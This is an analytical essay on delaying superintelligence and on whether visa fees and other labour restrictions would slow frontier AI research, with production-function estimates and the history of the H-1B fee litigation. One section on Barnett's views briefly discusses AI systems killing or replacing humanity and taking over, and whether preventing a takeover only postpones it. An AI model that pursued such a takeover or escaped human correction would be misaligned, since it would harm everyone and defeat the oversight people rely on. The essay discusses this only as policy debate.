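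Haggstrom also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a reasonable demand when a few companies are risking everyone's life, but a majority may not represent the people with the most to lose from waiting. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people do. A cancer patient, unlike a healthy 25-year-old, probably can't wait ten years for better odds.

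### Barnett's defence of the living

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says that we should judge AI policy mainly by its effects on people alive today, because those are the only effects anyone can predict. He sees no reason to treat AI differently from other policy areas. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, he argues, and nobody would start a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years.

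Barnett also denies that extinction caused by AI would be an astronomical loss in Bostrom's sense. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed humanity could build a civilisation and settle the galaxy themselves. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but he thinks we should weigh it against the billions of lives that AI could save, not against 10²³ future ones.

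Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgments are consistent with the break-even calculation, in which a ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by about 7 points. His estimate that a ten-year delay would kill nearly a billion people is too high, because about 620 million people die in a decade at the present rate, and AI might not have saved all of them.

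Several readers challenged the idea of replacement. Denkenberger replied that replacement removes the astronomical stakes only if a universe run by AI would be almost exactly as valuable as one run by people, because even a slight difference becomes enormous over billions of years. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it, in which case people gain just a brief extra period of control. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but pointed out that even a tiny chance of keeping it permanently makes the stakes astronomical again. Another reader, Tremlett, noted that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain their own power plants, leaving nothing to replace us.

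Denkenberger's reply rebuts the claim that the stakes are small, but it doesn't show that delay improves the distant future. Barnett's case is hardest to answer on this second point. Anyone who justifies delay by its effects over billions of years needs a reason to think those effects will last.

Barnett also argues, less convincingly, that delay would barely reduce the risk. He says that cars, planes and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that language models are improving in the same way. But this method only works if people survive the mistakes. The good behaviour of models that people can still correct is also limited evidence of how models would behave if people couldn't correct them.

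Barnett may also be too confident about the benefits. Guthmann, another reader, complained that Barnett can't claim not to know the harms of AI and then take its benefits for granted. Drug development is slow mostly for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Guthmann says that geneticists linked one immune-system protein to Crohn's disease in about 2000, but that a drug based on that link reached patients only a few years ago. He expects that if AI could do such research in 2030, it would have little effect on the medicines people take until the early 2040s.

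### Using the AI that already exists

People would keep the models they already have if frontier development slowed. A Semafor columnist, writing about a proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years, argues that current AI could produce years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped today. Most companies and hospitals have yet to make full use of it, and the main requirement is more data centres and other infrastructure.

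Any lives saved this way reduce what is lost by waiting. If existing AI could prevent a fifth of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the break-even threshold would fall from 0.75 points to 0.6. Large medical advances would matter even more. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live that long. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, which is a serious gap in a paper about when to launch.

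Barnett doubts that weaker AI could do so much. One reader suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing general language models. Barnett replied that medicine depends on whole industries as well as discoveries. More medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed large liquid helium plants that nobody had built. He thinks only AI that can do many different jobs could speed up both research and industry, and this is also the kind of AI that worries people.

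He is probably right that existing models can't supply the largest benefits, such as a cure for ageing. But his example also suggests a good use for a delay, since people could build factories, laboratories and clinics and have them ready when better AI arrives. A blanket cut in skilled visas would make this harder, because it would keep out doctors, biologists and engineers along with AI researchers.

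## How much does AI progress depend on researchers rather than computing power?

Nobody has measured how much AI research would slow down if some of the researchers left, and the earlier figure of 3.5 per cent for losing a tenth of them was only a guess. The slowdown would depend on what is holding research back. A company with more good ideas than computers to test them on can lose some researchers with little effect, but every loss slows down a company whose computers stand idle until someone designs the next experiment.

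### A formula for research output

Economists often describe situations like this with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, which for an AI company is its algorithmic progress in a year. L is research labour and K is research compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute, and r sets how easily one can replace the other.

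Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). When researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down raises its ratio of compute to labour by 2 per cent if the elasticity is 2, by 1 per cent if it is 1, and not at all if it is 0.

Labour and compute are complements when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. At 0, they are like drivers and lorries, where an extra lorry is useless without someone to drive it. Above 1, they are substitutes, so a company with few researchers can make up for much of the shortage by having computers try thousands of variations on an idea. At exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use L^a × K^(1 − a) instead.

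For example, if labour and compute count equally (a = 0.5) and both start at 1, output is also 1. Suppose labour is then halved. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1, so the labour term is 0.5 × 0.5^(−1) = 1 and the compute term is still 0.5. Their sum is 1.5, and raising it to the power of −1 gives an output of 0.67.

| Elasticity | Output after losing a tenth of labour | Output after losing half | Output after losing nine-tenths | Research compute needed to make up for losing half |
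|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 1.7 times as much |

At every elasticity except 0, losing a tenth of labour reduces output by about 5 per cent, and losing half reduces it by roughly 30 per cent. The elasticity makes a large difference only when the cut is drastic or when the company tries to replace the lost labour with computing power. A company that loses half its researchers can restore its output by buying 67 per cent more computing power if the elasticity is 2, but no amount of computing power would be enough if the elasticity is 0.5.

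For a small cut in research labour, such as a visa limit might cause, the weight a matters much more than the elasticity. A company's spending gives some idea of this weight. If the company buys the mix of labour and compute that yields the most research for its money, a small cut in labour reduces output by the percentage cut multiplied by labour's share of that spending. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, spend 25 to 28 per cent of their combined research computing and staff costs on staff. On that basis, losing a tenth of their staff would reduce their research output by 2.5 to 3 per cent.

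That estimate could be too high or too low. The payrolls include people who do no research, which pushes it up. But a company can't hire more brilliant researchers at the going rate, as it can buy more chips, so spending may understate how much those researchers contribute.

The table also assumes that labour and compute start in balance. If the elasticity is 0 and a company has 20 per cent more researchers than its computers can support, it can lose a sixth of them without slowing its progress.

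### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They used data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and assumed that each company uses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute that will get its research done.

The elasticity measures how much the mix of computing power and researchers changes when their relative price changes. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0, a company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, so computing becomes a smaller share of its spending on the two. With an elasticity of 1, it doubles its compute per researcher, and the split of spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, it buys six times as much compute per researcher, so it spends three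 times as much on computing relative to wages.

Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. In Whitfill and Wu's simpler model, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that researchers and compute are good substitutes. With equal weights on labour and compute, a company that lost nine-tenths of its labour would keep 46 per cent of its output.

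The other model measures compute as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company's research compute and its training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Each calculation has become cheaper, but each experiment needs so many more calculations that its cost has risen faster than wages. Companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if nothing else could replace them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from 0, which would mean that halving the labour halves the output.

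The choice between the two models depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that if plain compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that small experiments are enough. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen over the past ten years. If researchers depended on those experiments, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't.

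Sceptics reply that ideas that help small models often do nothing for large ones, or make them worse. Researchers also probably could not have learned to train reasoning models by experimenting on something as weak as GPT-2. Probably some kinds of research need experiments near the frontier and others don't, so neither model of AI progress is right for all research.

The data can't settle this. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and many of them involve guesswork. Reliable pay figures exist for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. The staff counts include employees who aren't researchers. To estimate research compute, they took a ratio from a news report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in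 every year. An earlier estimate implies a very different ratio, because it found that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing that year.

A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates as long as it stays constant, because they depend on changes over time. But a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is the quantity the second model is meant to examine. That model can then only test whether, for a given size of training run, companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to computing prices. They didn't, and this alone produces the elasticity of roughly 0. This is weak evidence that labour and experiments can't replace each other, because AI companies were hiring fast throughout the period for many reasons.

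The higher estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. An estimate of 0.89 would mean that researchers and compute are mild complements.

Evidence from other industries points to the middle of the range. Forethought cites an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argues that it is probably higher for AI research, between about 0.83 and 1. One reason is that economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, because people invent ways of working that suit whatever they have most of. If this is also true of AI companies, a labour restriction would slow them most at first, and less as they reorganised.

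I would not put much trust in any single estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, but the exact value makes little difference for moderate cuts in labour. If the two inputs have equal weights and computing power is held fixed, halving labour reduces output to 0.69 of its original level with an elasticity of 0.7, and to 0.71 with an elasticity of 1.

### SlowCorp and NormalCorp

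Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers another way to judge how much labour matters, by comparing two imaginary AI companies. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and a year to work. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 people, none of them better than the typical employee of a frontier company. It has 500 million chips, however, so both companies use about the same total computing power.

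Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if slow, scarce and mediocre staff would be such a handicap, replacing human researchers with a huge number of fast, excellent AI systems should speed up research at least as dramatically. For a labour restriction, the useful part is the comparison between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, because it reduces labour while keeping total compute the same. If their guess is right, that reduction would eliminate at least about nine-tenths of the progress.

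This is hard to apply to real companies, partly because researchers given only a week would lose much of it getting started. AI companies have also organised their work around the staff and computers they actually have. If a company suddenly found itself in SlowCorp's position, with 625,000 chips for each researcher, its staff wouldn't know what to do with them. A company that had always worked this way would have automated the tuning of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, though nobody can say by how much. A sudden cut in labour is more like the case where the company has had no time to adapt, while a visa limit that has been in force for a decade is more like the case where it has.

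Greenblatt and Lifland discuss another difficulty themselves. A farmer who has the right amount of water for a field would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth as much, but would gain little from a hundred times more. If AI companies have a similar balance between labour and compute, losing researchers would hurt them far more than gaining researchers would help. In Forethought's calculation, an elasticity of about 0.7 means that even an unlimited supply of researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. So people who expect a shortage of compute to hold back automated research have some reason to expect labour restrictions to work, unless they think companies already have more researchers than their compute can support.

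Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the balance is so delicate. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and it remained useful. The sceptics again answer that the number of experiments near the frontier didn't grow.

SlowCorp has less than a hundredth of NormalCorp's labour. Few people would deny that losing that much labour would be crippling, but we can infer little from this about the effect of losing one researcher in ten.

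### Trading researchers for computers

Ryan Greenblatt has also made a rough estimate that applies to smaller changes. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he suggests this formula for the pace of algorithmic progress:

pace = (researcher speed)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This production function has an elasticity of 1 and puts slightly more weight on labour than on compute. It implies that doubling a company's research compute would have about the same effect as making all its researchers 1.8 times faster, and that halving the researchers' speed would slow algorithmic progress by 32 per cent.

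The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt thinks that anything from 0.3 to 0.7 is somewhat plausible for labour. Doubling the compute helps as much as making researchers 1.35 times as fast if the labour exponent is 0.7, or five times as fast if it is 0.3. Halving researchers' speed would slow progress by 19 per cent at an exponent of 0.3 and by 38 per cent at 0.7.

Competition between companies offers rough evidence on this question. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with less compute probably can't make up for it with talent. Their researchers are good and have strong reasons to use compute efficiently, but the richer companies probably have the best researchers too, and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

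This is consistent with talent mattering slightly more than compute but not enough to close the gap. In Greenblatt's formula, a company with a tenth of the compute would need researchers who worked 6.6 times faster to keep up, and no company can hire people like that. A better test of a labour restriction would be a company with plenty of chips that loses many of its researchers, but there is no good example.

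### Losing average researchers and losing the best

Doubling the number of researchers helps less than doubling the speed at which they work. Some steps have to happen in order, since nobody can interpret an experiment before it finishes. Large groups also spend more time coordinating, and several teams may have the same idea. Economists account for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1.

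Greenblatt and Lifland model useful labour as the number of staff raised to a power, which is about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Each step roughly triples useful labour, although the first multiplies the staff by five and the second by fifty. A company that loses a tenth of its staff loses about 7 per cent of its useful labour with a power of 0.7, and 3 per cent with a power of 0.3.

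These figures treat all researchers as equally good, which they are not. Forethought reports that eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. In Greenblatt's formula, the existing staff would have to work more than 25 times as fast to have the same effect. Eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI researchers see large differences in ability among their colleagues.

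Researchers who choose experiments well matter partly because computing power is limited. Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a year. If the person choosing them picks ideas that work one time in five, the company gets 20 improvements. If a less gifted colleague picks ideas that work one time in twenty, it gets five, and would need to run four times as many experiments to get 20. Losing someone who chooses well can therefore slow progress more than losing dozens of people who run the experiments.

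However, the frontier as a whole may lose less than the researcher's own company does. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several rivals built their own within months, according to Epoch AI. Copying a proven method is easier than discovering it, but it is rare for only one person to be close to a discovery.

The design of a restriction therefore matters as well as its size. A visa lottery turns away the best applicants as often as the rest. A flat fee mostly removes people whose work is worth only slightly more than they cost to employ, so the best researchers are the last to go. An organised refusal could have a disproportionately large effect if those who joined were the people who choose the experiments.

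### Better methods and bigger training runs

Even a severe shortage of researchers would slow only part of AI progress. The rest comes largely from bigger training runs, whose growth depends mainly on money, chips and electricity. Restricting labour does not affect that growth, whereas limiting compute could slow both larger training runs and the experiments that lead to better methods.

Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that better methods account for most of the progress. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made a similar point on the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic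 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and that outsiders had generally assumed they used more.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* includes some of the supporting figures. Kaplan compared models on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and on an index of overall capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well. This stage also uses computing power, so better methods don't fully explain the higher scores.

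Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year allows a rougher calculation of the share of progress that comes from algorithms. The researchers looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds on its own. Any improvement beyond that in newer frontier models counts as algorithmic.

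On Epoch AI's scale, frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year. With no growth in training compute, better algorithms would still have added about 0.3 units, just over half of the total. But the result depends heavily on which Llama family the researchers use. The estimated gain is four- or fivefold a year with two of the families and twentyfold with the third, and the full uncertainty range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Algorithms could therefore account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of progress. If outsiders also overestimated the training compute of earlier models, as McCandlish says they did for Claude, the true share is probably in the upper part of that range.

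The pace may also have changed since Epoch AI collected its data in 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic has also sped up. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the independent evaluator METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and suspects that much of the speed-up comes from AI systems doing research labour.

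Even with training compute ruled out, research compute could explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computers for their experiments. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent. This shows how hard it is to credit progress to either research labour or compute when companies increase both together.

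Algorithms and training compute are hard to separate for a similar reason. Some methods save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. As training runs grow, such a method produces more "algorithmic progress" without further research, and a labour restriction wouldn't affect that part. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

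Greenblatt assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms. We can use this share, his formula and an exponent of 0.7 on the number of researchers to estimate how long losing staff would delay a system that is otherwise three years away. In the last column, we assume instead that all progress comes from algorithms.

| Share of researchers lost | Pace of algorithmic progress | Delay if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress | Delay if algorithms supply all of it |
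|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 1 month | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 0.77 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 0.41 | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |

These delays are based on the assumptions that every frontier company loses the same share of its researchers, that those who leave are as good as those who stay, and that nobody buys extra computers or uses more AI to replace them. A restriction would have to be drastic to delay the system by even a year. If every frontier company lost 4 per cent of its researchers, about the share of Anthropic's staff that H-1B approvals could account for, the system would arrive 12 to 17 days later.

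## Do AI companies hire fewer researchers when researchers cost more?

Those delays depend on frontier companies losing researchers. A visa fee or a tax makes researchers more expensive, but a company that can afford the extra cost may keep hiring as before.

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. If researchers become 10 per cent more expensive and a company buys 5 per cent fewer hours of research, its elasticity of demand is 0.5.

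An employer's reaction to higher researcher costs depends on how much more the work is worth than it costs. Suppose a rich AI company and a start-up each have ten research posts that cost $500,000 a year to fill. The work in each post is worth at least $1 million a year to the AI company, but only $550,000 to the start-up. With an extra charge of $100,000 a year per post, the start-up would cut all ten posts and the AI company would cut none. If the AI company is growing and hires the start-up's researchers, the charge will have moved ten people into frontier AI development.

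### A fee and a cap

The H-1B visa has a price and an annual cap of 85,000 new visas, 20,000 of which go to people with advanced degrees. Employers have used up the whole supply every year for two decades, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026). An employer whose candidate wins the lottery can petition the immigration service once the Department of Labor has certified the job. A candidate who lives abroad then collects the visa from a US consulate.

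When there are more candidates than visas, a fee may reduce the number of candidates without reducing the number of visas issued. Suppose there are 100 visas, and an AI company enters 20 candidates while other employers enter 180. If a fee drives away 75 of the other employers' candidates, 125 candidates remain for the 100 visas.

| | AI company's candidates | Other candidates | Visas | Visas the AI company can expect |
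|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 20 | 180 | 100 | 10 |
| Fee | 20 | 105 | 100 | 16 |
| Cap halved, no fee | 20 | 180 | 50 | 5 |

The AI company ends up with six more foreign researchers under the fee. Halving the cap leaves it with five fewer, and it can't simply pay to get them back.

Something like the second row may have happened in 2026. Business Today reports that employers registered 211,600 candidates for the 2027 allocation, down from 343,981 the year before. There were still about two and a half candidates for each visa, but the average candidate's odds rose from roughly one in four to two in five. The fee was only one reason registrations fell. An immigration lawyer said that uncertainty about the rules had led some employers to skip the lottery, and a December 2025 rule had changed the lottery to favour better-paid candidates.

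The new H-1B lottery also makes the cap less of a restraint on AI companies, because a company can now improve its odds by paying more. Even a strict cap applies only to new entrants, so a company can still hire an H-1B worker away from another American employer. When the total number of researchers shrinks, the richest companies can therefore be the last to run short of researchers.

### Who had to pay the $100,000 fee

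President Trump signed the proclamation imposing the $100,000 fee on 19 September 2025, and it took effect two days later. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 for each visa. The new fee was a one-time payment that applied mostly to recruits outside the United States. Foreign students already in the country could switch to an H-1B without paying it (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*), and they make up a large share of new H-1B workers.

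This left AI companies with many people they could hire without paying the added cost. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates that international students make up about 90,600 of the 113,600 full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities.

Very few employers paid the $100,000 H-1B fee. According to Caldwell, Trump said in September 2026 that more than 700 petitions had included the payment, which is less than 1 per cent of a year's capped visas. The White House also says that requests to process H-1B workers through consulates fell by nearly 97 per cent (Hindustan Times, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*, 2026).

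The 97 per cent fall in requests could have happened with little change in demand for researchers. Taken alone, it suggests that demand is extremely elastic, because the fee adds about 22 per cent to the wage cost of a worker who earns $150,000 a year and stays for three years. But many employers found another way to fill the job. *Trump’s $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026) cites a lawyer whose clients all avoided the fee by hiring H-1B workers from other companies or using routes that it didn't cover. Other employers may have been waiting for the courts to rule.

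### The fee in court

American courts have disagreed about whether the president could impose the fee. A court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had brought the case, appealed. In June 2026, a court in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, ruling that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. The government kept collecting the fee but had to stop on 24 July, when an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, according to The National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026).

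In September, Trump nevertheless extended the fee until September 2027. Twelve days later, a California judge blocked federal agencies from enforcing it because they had skipped the required rule-making process. The government appealed on 9 October and asked the judge to pause the case. A hearing on that request is due on 14 January 2027, according to National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026).

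Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports that the immigration service had begun approving petitions without the fee by late October. The fee was still blocked on 4 December, according to Foresight Law Offices' *The 100,000 Dollar H 1B Visa Fee Hurdle* (2026). But the government says it will collect the fee if the courts allow it, so employers who recruit abroad still risk having to pay it.

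A separate fee, proposed by the Department of Homeland Security in August 2026, could affect AI companies much more. It would add $103,265 to every H-1B petition that counts towards the cap, including petitions for foreign students already in the United States, who would otherwise have avoided the charge. The public comment period closed in September, but the department had not issued a final rule when The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) appeared. The fee could take effect as early as March 2027, when registration for the next lottery opens.

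### Hiring while the fee was in force

Federal labour filings from early 2026 offer some evidence of how AI companies reacted. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, certified applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI and from 641 to 765 at the chip maker Nvidia. They fell by 64 per cent at Google, 30 per cent at Amazon, 20 per cent at Microsoft and 3 per cent at Meta.

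The quarter in both reports is January to March 2026. Business Today calls it the second quarter of fiscal 2026, because the US government's financial year begins in October, while Munis (2026), in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, calls it the first quarter of the year. Nvidia's figures confirm the dates. The company had 434 certified applications from October to December 2025, according to Particle.news' *Big Tech H-1B Filings Drop in Q1 FY2026*. Adding the 765 from January to March gives 1,199, which matches the roughly 1,200 that Financial Express' *Why is Nvidia adding hundreds of H-1B workers* reports for the half-year. The fee was in force throughout those six months.

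The increases show that the fee didn't stop frontier companies from seeking foreign workers. But they are only weak evidence that it had no effect, because these companies were growing very fast and might have hired more without it. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by 85 per cent in a year. Its approvals for new H-1B employees had already risen by 29 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 50 per cent in fiscal 2025, before the fee existed. The 19 per cent rise in applications is smaller than either, so the fee may have limited Nvidia's applications, although approvals and applications are different measures.

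A certified application also may not lead to a new hire. The employer may never file a petition, or the immigration service may reject it. The counts include promotions and transfers from other companies, which may not trigger the fee. One application can also cover several positions. The U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) lists 7,663 certified positions for Nvidia in the half-year, more than six for every application. Across all employers, it lists about 472,000 positions, more than five times the yearly cap on new H-1B visas.

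Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers are small enough that a few new teams could explain the increases. Nobody has published how many of the 122 applications were for people abroad, so we don't know whether either company had to pay anything.

The contrast between AI companies and "Big Tech" is also misleading, because Google builds frontier models too. If the fee caused its 64 per cent fall, a leading AI developer cut its foreign hiring sharply in response. But Google was also laying people off, and most of the applications may have had little to do with frontier research. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, the Department of Labor certified about 4,000 of Google's applications for new employment, and only 179 were for computer and information research scientists. Engineers who work on frontier models may be classified as software developers, though, so the job titles don't show how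 many of the applications were for frontier research.

### A small cost beside the salaries

Paying the fee for all 63 of OpenAI's applications would have cost $6.3 million, or 0.9 per cent of the roughly $700 million the company reportedly spent on salaries in 2024. Those applications cover only one quarter, but four such quarters would cost about $25 million, or 3.6 per cent of salaries. The real share would be lower if OpenAI's payroll has grown since 2024, or if the fee did not apply to many of the applications.

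*Jensen Huang shrugs off Trump’s $100K visa fee* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Nvidia faced a potential bill of $147 million from the $100,000 fee and said it would pay. The company later took in more than 500 times that amount in a single quarter. Its research scientists can earn up to $356,500 a year in base pay, according to NDTV's *Amid Layoffs In US, Nvidia To Hire H-1B Talent*. Spread over three years, the fee adds about 9 per cent to that top salary, not counting shares and bonuses.

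The $100,000 fee is tiny compared with what companies pay the most sought-after researchers. It is a thousandth of a $100 million pay package, and companies offered several packages of that size in 2025. Meta's reported billion-dollar offer works out at over $450,000 a day. In 2026, a recruiter told Business Insider that leading AI companies would see the fee as "a rounding error" compared with the cost of missing the right researcher.

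This bidding shows that a few researchers are worth enormous sums to AI companies, but not how much hiring would fall if researchers cost more (the elasticity of demand). Pay rose because the companies wanted researchers more. Similarly, umbrella sales and prices can both go up when it rains, but a tax on umbrellas would still discourage some buyers.

Very high salaries let companies pass a tax on to researchers. Suppose someone could earn $1 million a year in finance but is worth $10 million to several AI companies, which bid the salary up to that level. If the government taxes the job at $2 million a year, the companies can offer $8 million and the researcher will still accept. The tax would have to exceed $9 million before the researcher left the field. An engineer who earns $500,000 and could earn $450,000 elsewhere might leave over a much smaller tax.

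### How large the cost would have to be

If the elasticity of demand stays constant, we can calculate what it would take to reduce a company's research labour:

hours after the charge / hours before = (new cost / old cost)^(−e)

Here e is the elasticity of demand. The table gives the extra yearly cost that would be needed for each researcher, starting from $500,000.

| Elasticity of demand | Extra cost to cut hours by 10% | Extra cost to cut hours by half |
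|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $262,000 | $7.5 million |
| 0.5 | $117,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 | $56,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $27,000 | $207,000 |

The company would have to pay this every year for every researcher, foreign or American. H-1B approvals could account for about 4 per cent of Anthropic's staff, so a $100,000 fee for each, spread over three years, would average only about $1,300 a year per employee. Even with an elasticity of 2, a 10 per cent cut in researchers would take twenty times as much.

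Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for AI researchers, but we can estimate it from the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. The usual formula is:

e = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here s is the share of research spending that goes on staff, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and η is the percentage by which the company cuts its research when research as a whole becomes 1 per cent more expensive. If the research budget is fixed, η is 1. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, s is about 0.25, so values of σ between 0.7 and 1 give an elasticity of demand of about 0.8 to 1. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, roughly 0 and 2.58, give elasticities of demand of 0.25 and 2.2.

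If demand for researchers is highly elastic, even a modest charge would make AI companies hire fewer of them. But demand would be that elastic because computers could do much of the researchers' work, so hiring fewer might not slow AI much. If computers couldn't replace them, the companies would keep most of their researchers and pay the charge.

In both cases, a modest charge reduces research by about the same amount. Suppose a company spends $25 million of a fixed $100 million research budget on staff. A charge that raises staff costs by 20 per cent adds about $5 million to the cost of the same research, so the company can afford roughly 5 per cent less. If its budget doubled every year, it would make up the difference in less than a month. A company willing to spend whatever it took to stay ahead might not cut its research at all.

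### Who stops hiring first

Schools have reacted to the fee much more strongly than AI companies have. Davies and Mochernak (2026), in *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty*, found that the Long Beach school district had stopped recruiting abroad while the fee's future was uncertain, because it couldn't afford the cost. The Corona-Norco district had brought in Mandarin teachers from China and Taiwan, but now prefers people who can already work in the United States. The courts had already blocked the fee when the article was written, so even the risk of having to pay it was enough to deter these employers.

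Bodley reports that some of the most valuable American start-ups also hired more H-1B workers after the fee took effect, while the gap between the best-funded start-ups and the rest widened. A Federal Reserve study that Munis cites found that companies that won the H-1B lottery gained staff and revenue and were more likely to survive. A fee that keeps small companies out of the lottery could therefore protect large AI companies from future competitors. People who would rather oversee a few developers than many might welcome this, but it wouldn't slow frontier AI development much.

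A safety charity with a $2 million budget would spend a tenth of it on fees if it recruited two researchers from abroad. If it couldn't afford the fees, the researchers might take jobs at a frontier company, where some would work on safety but others would help make models more capable.

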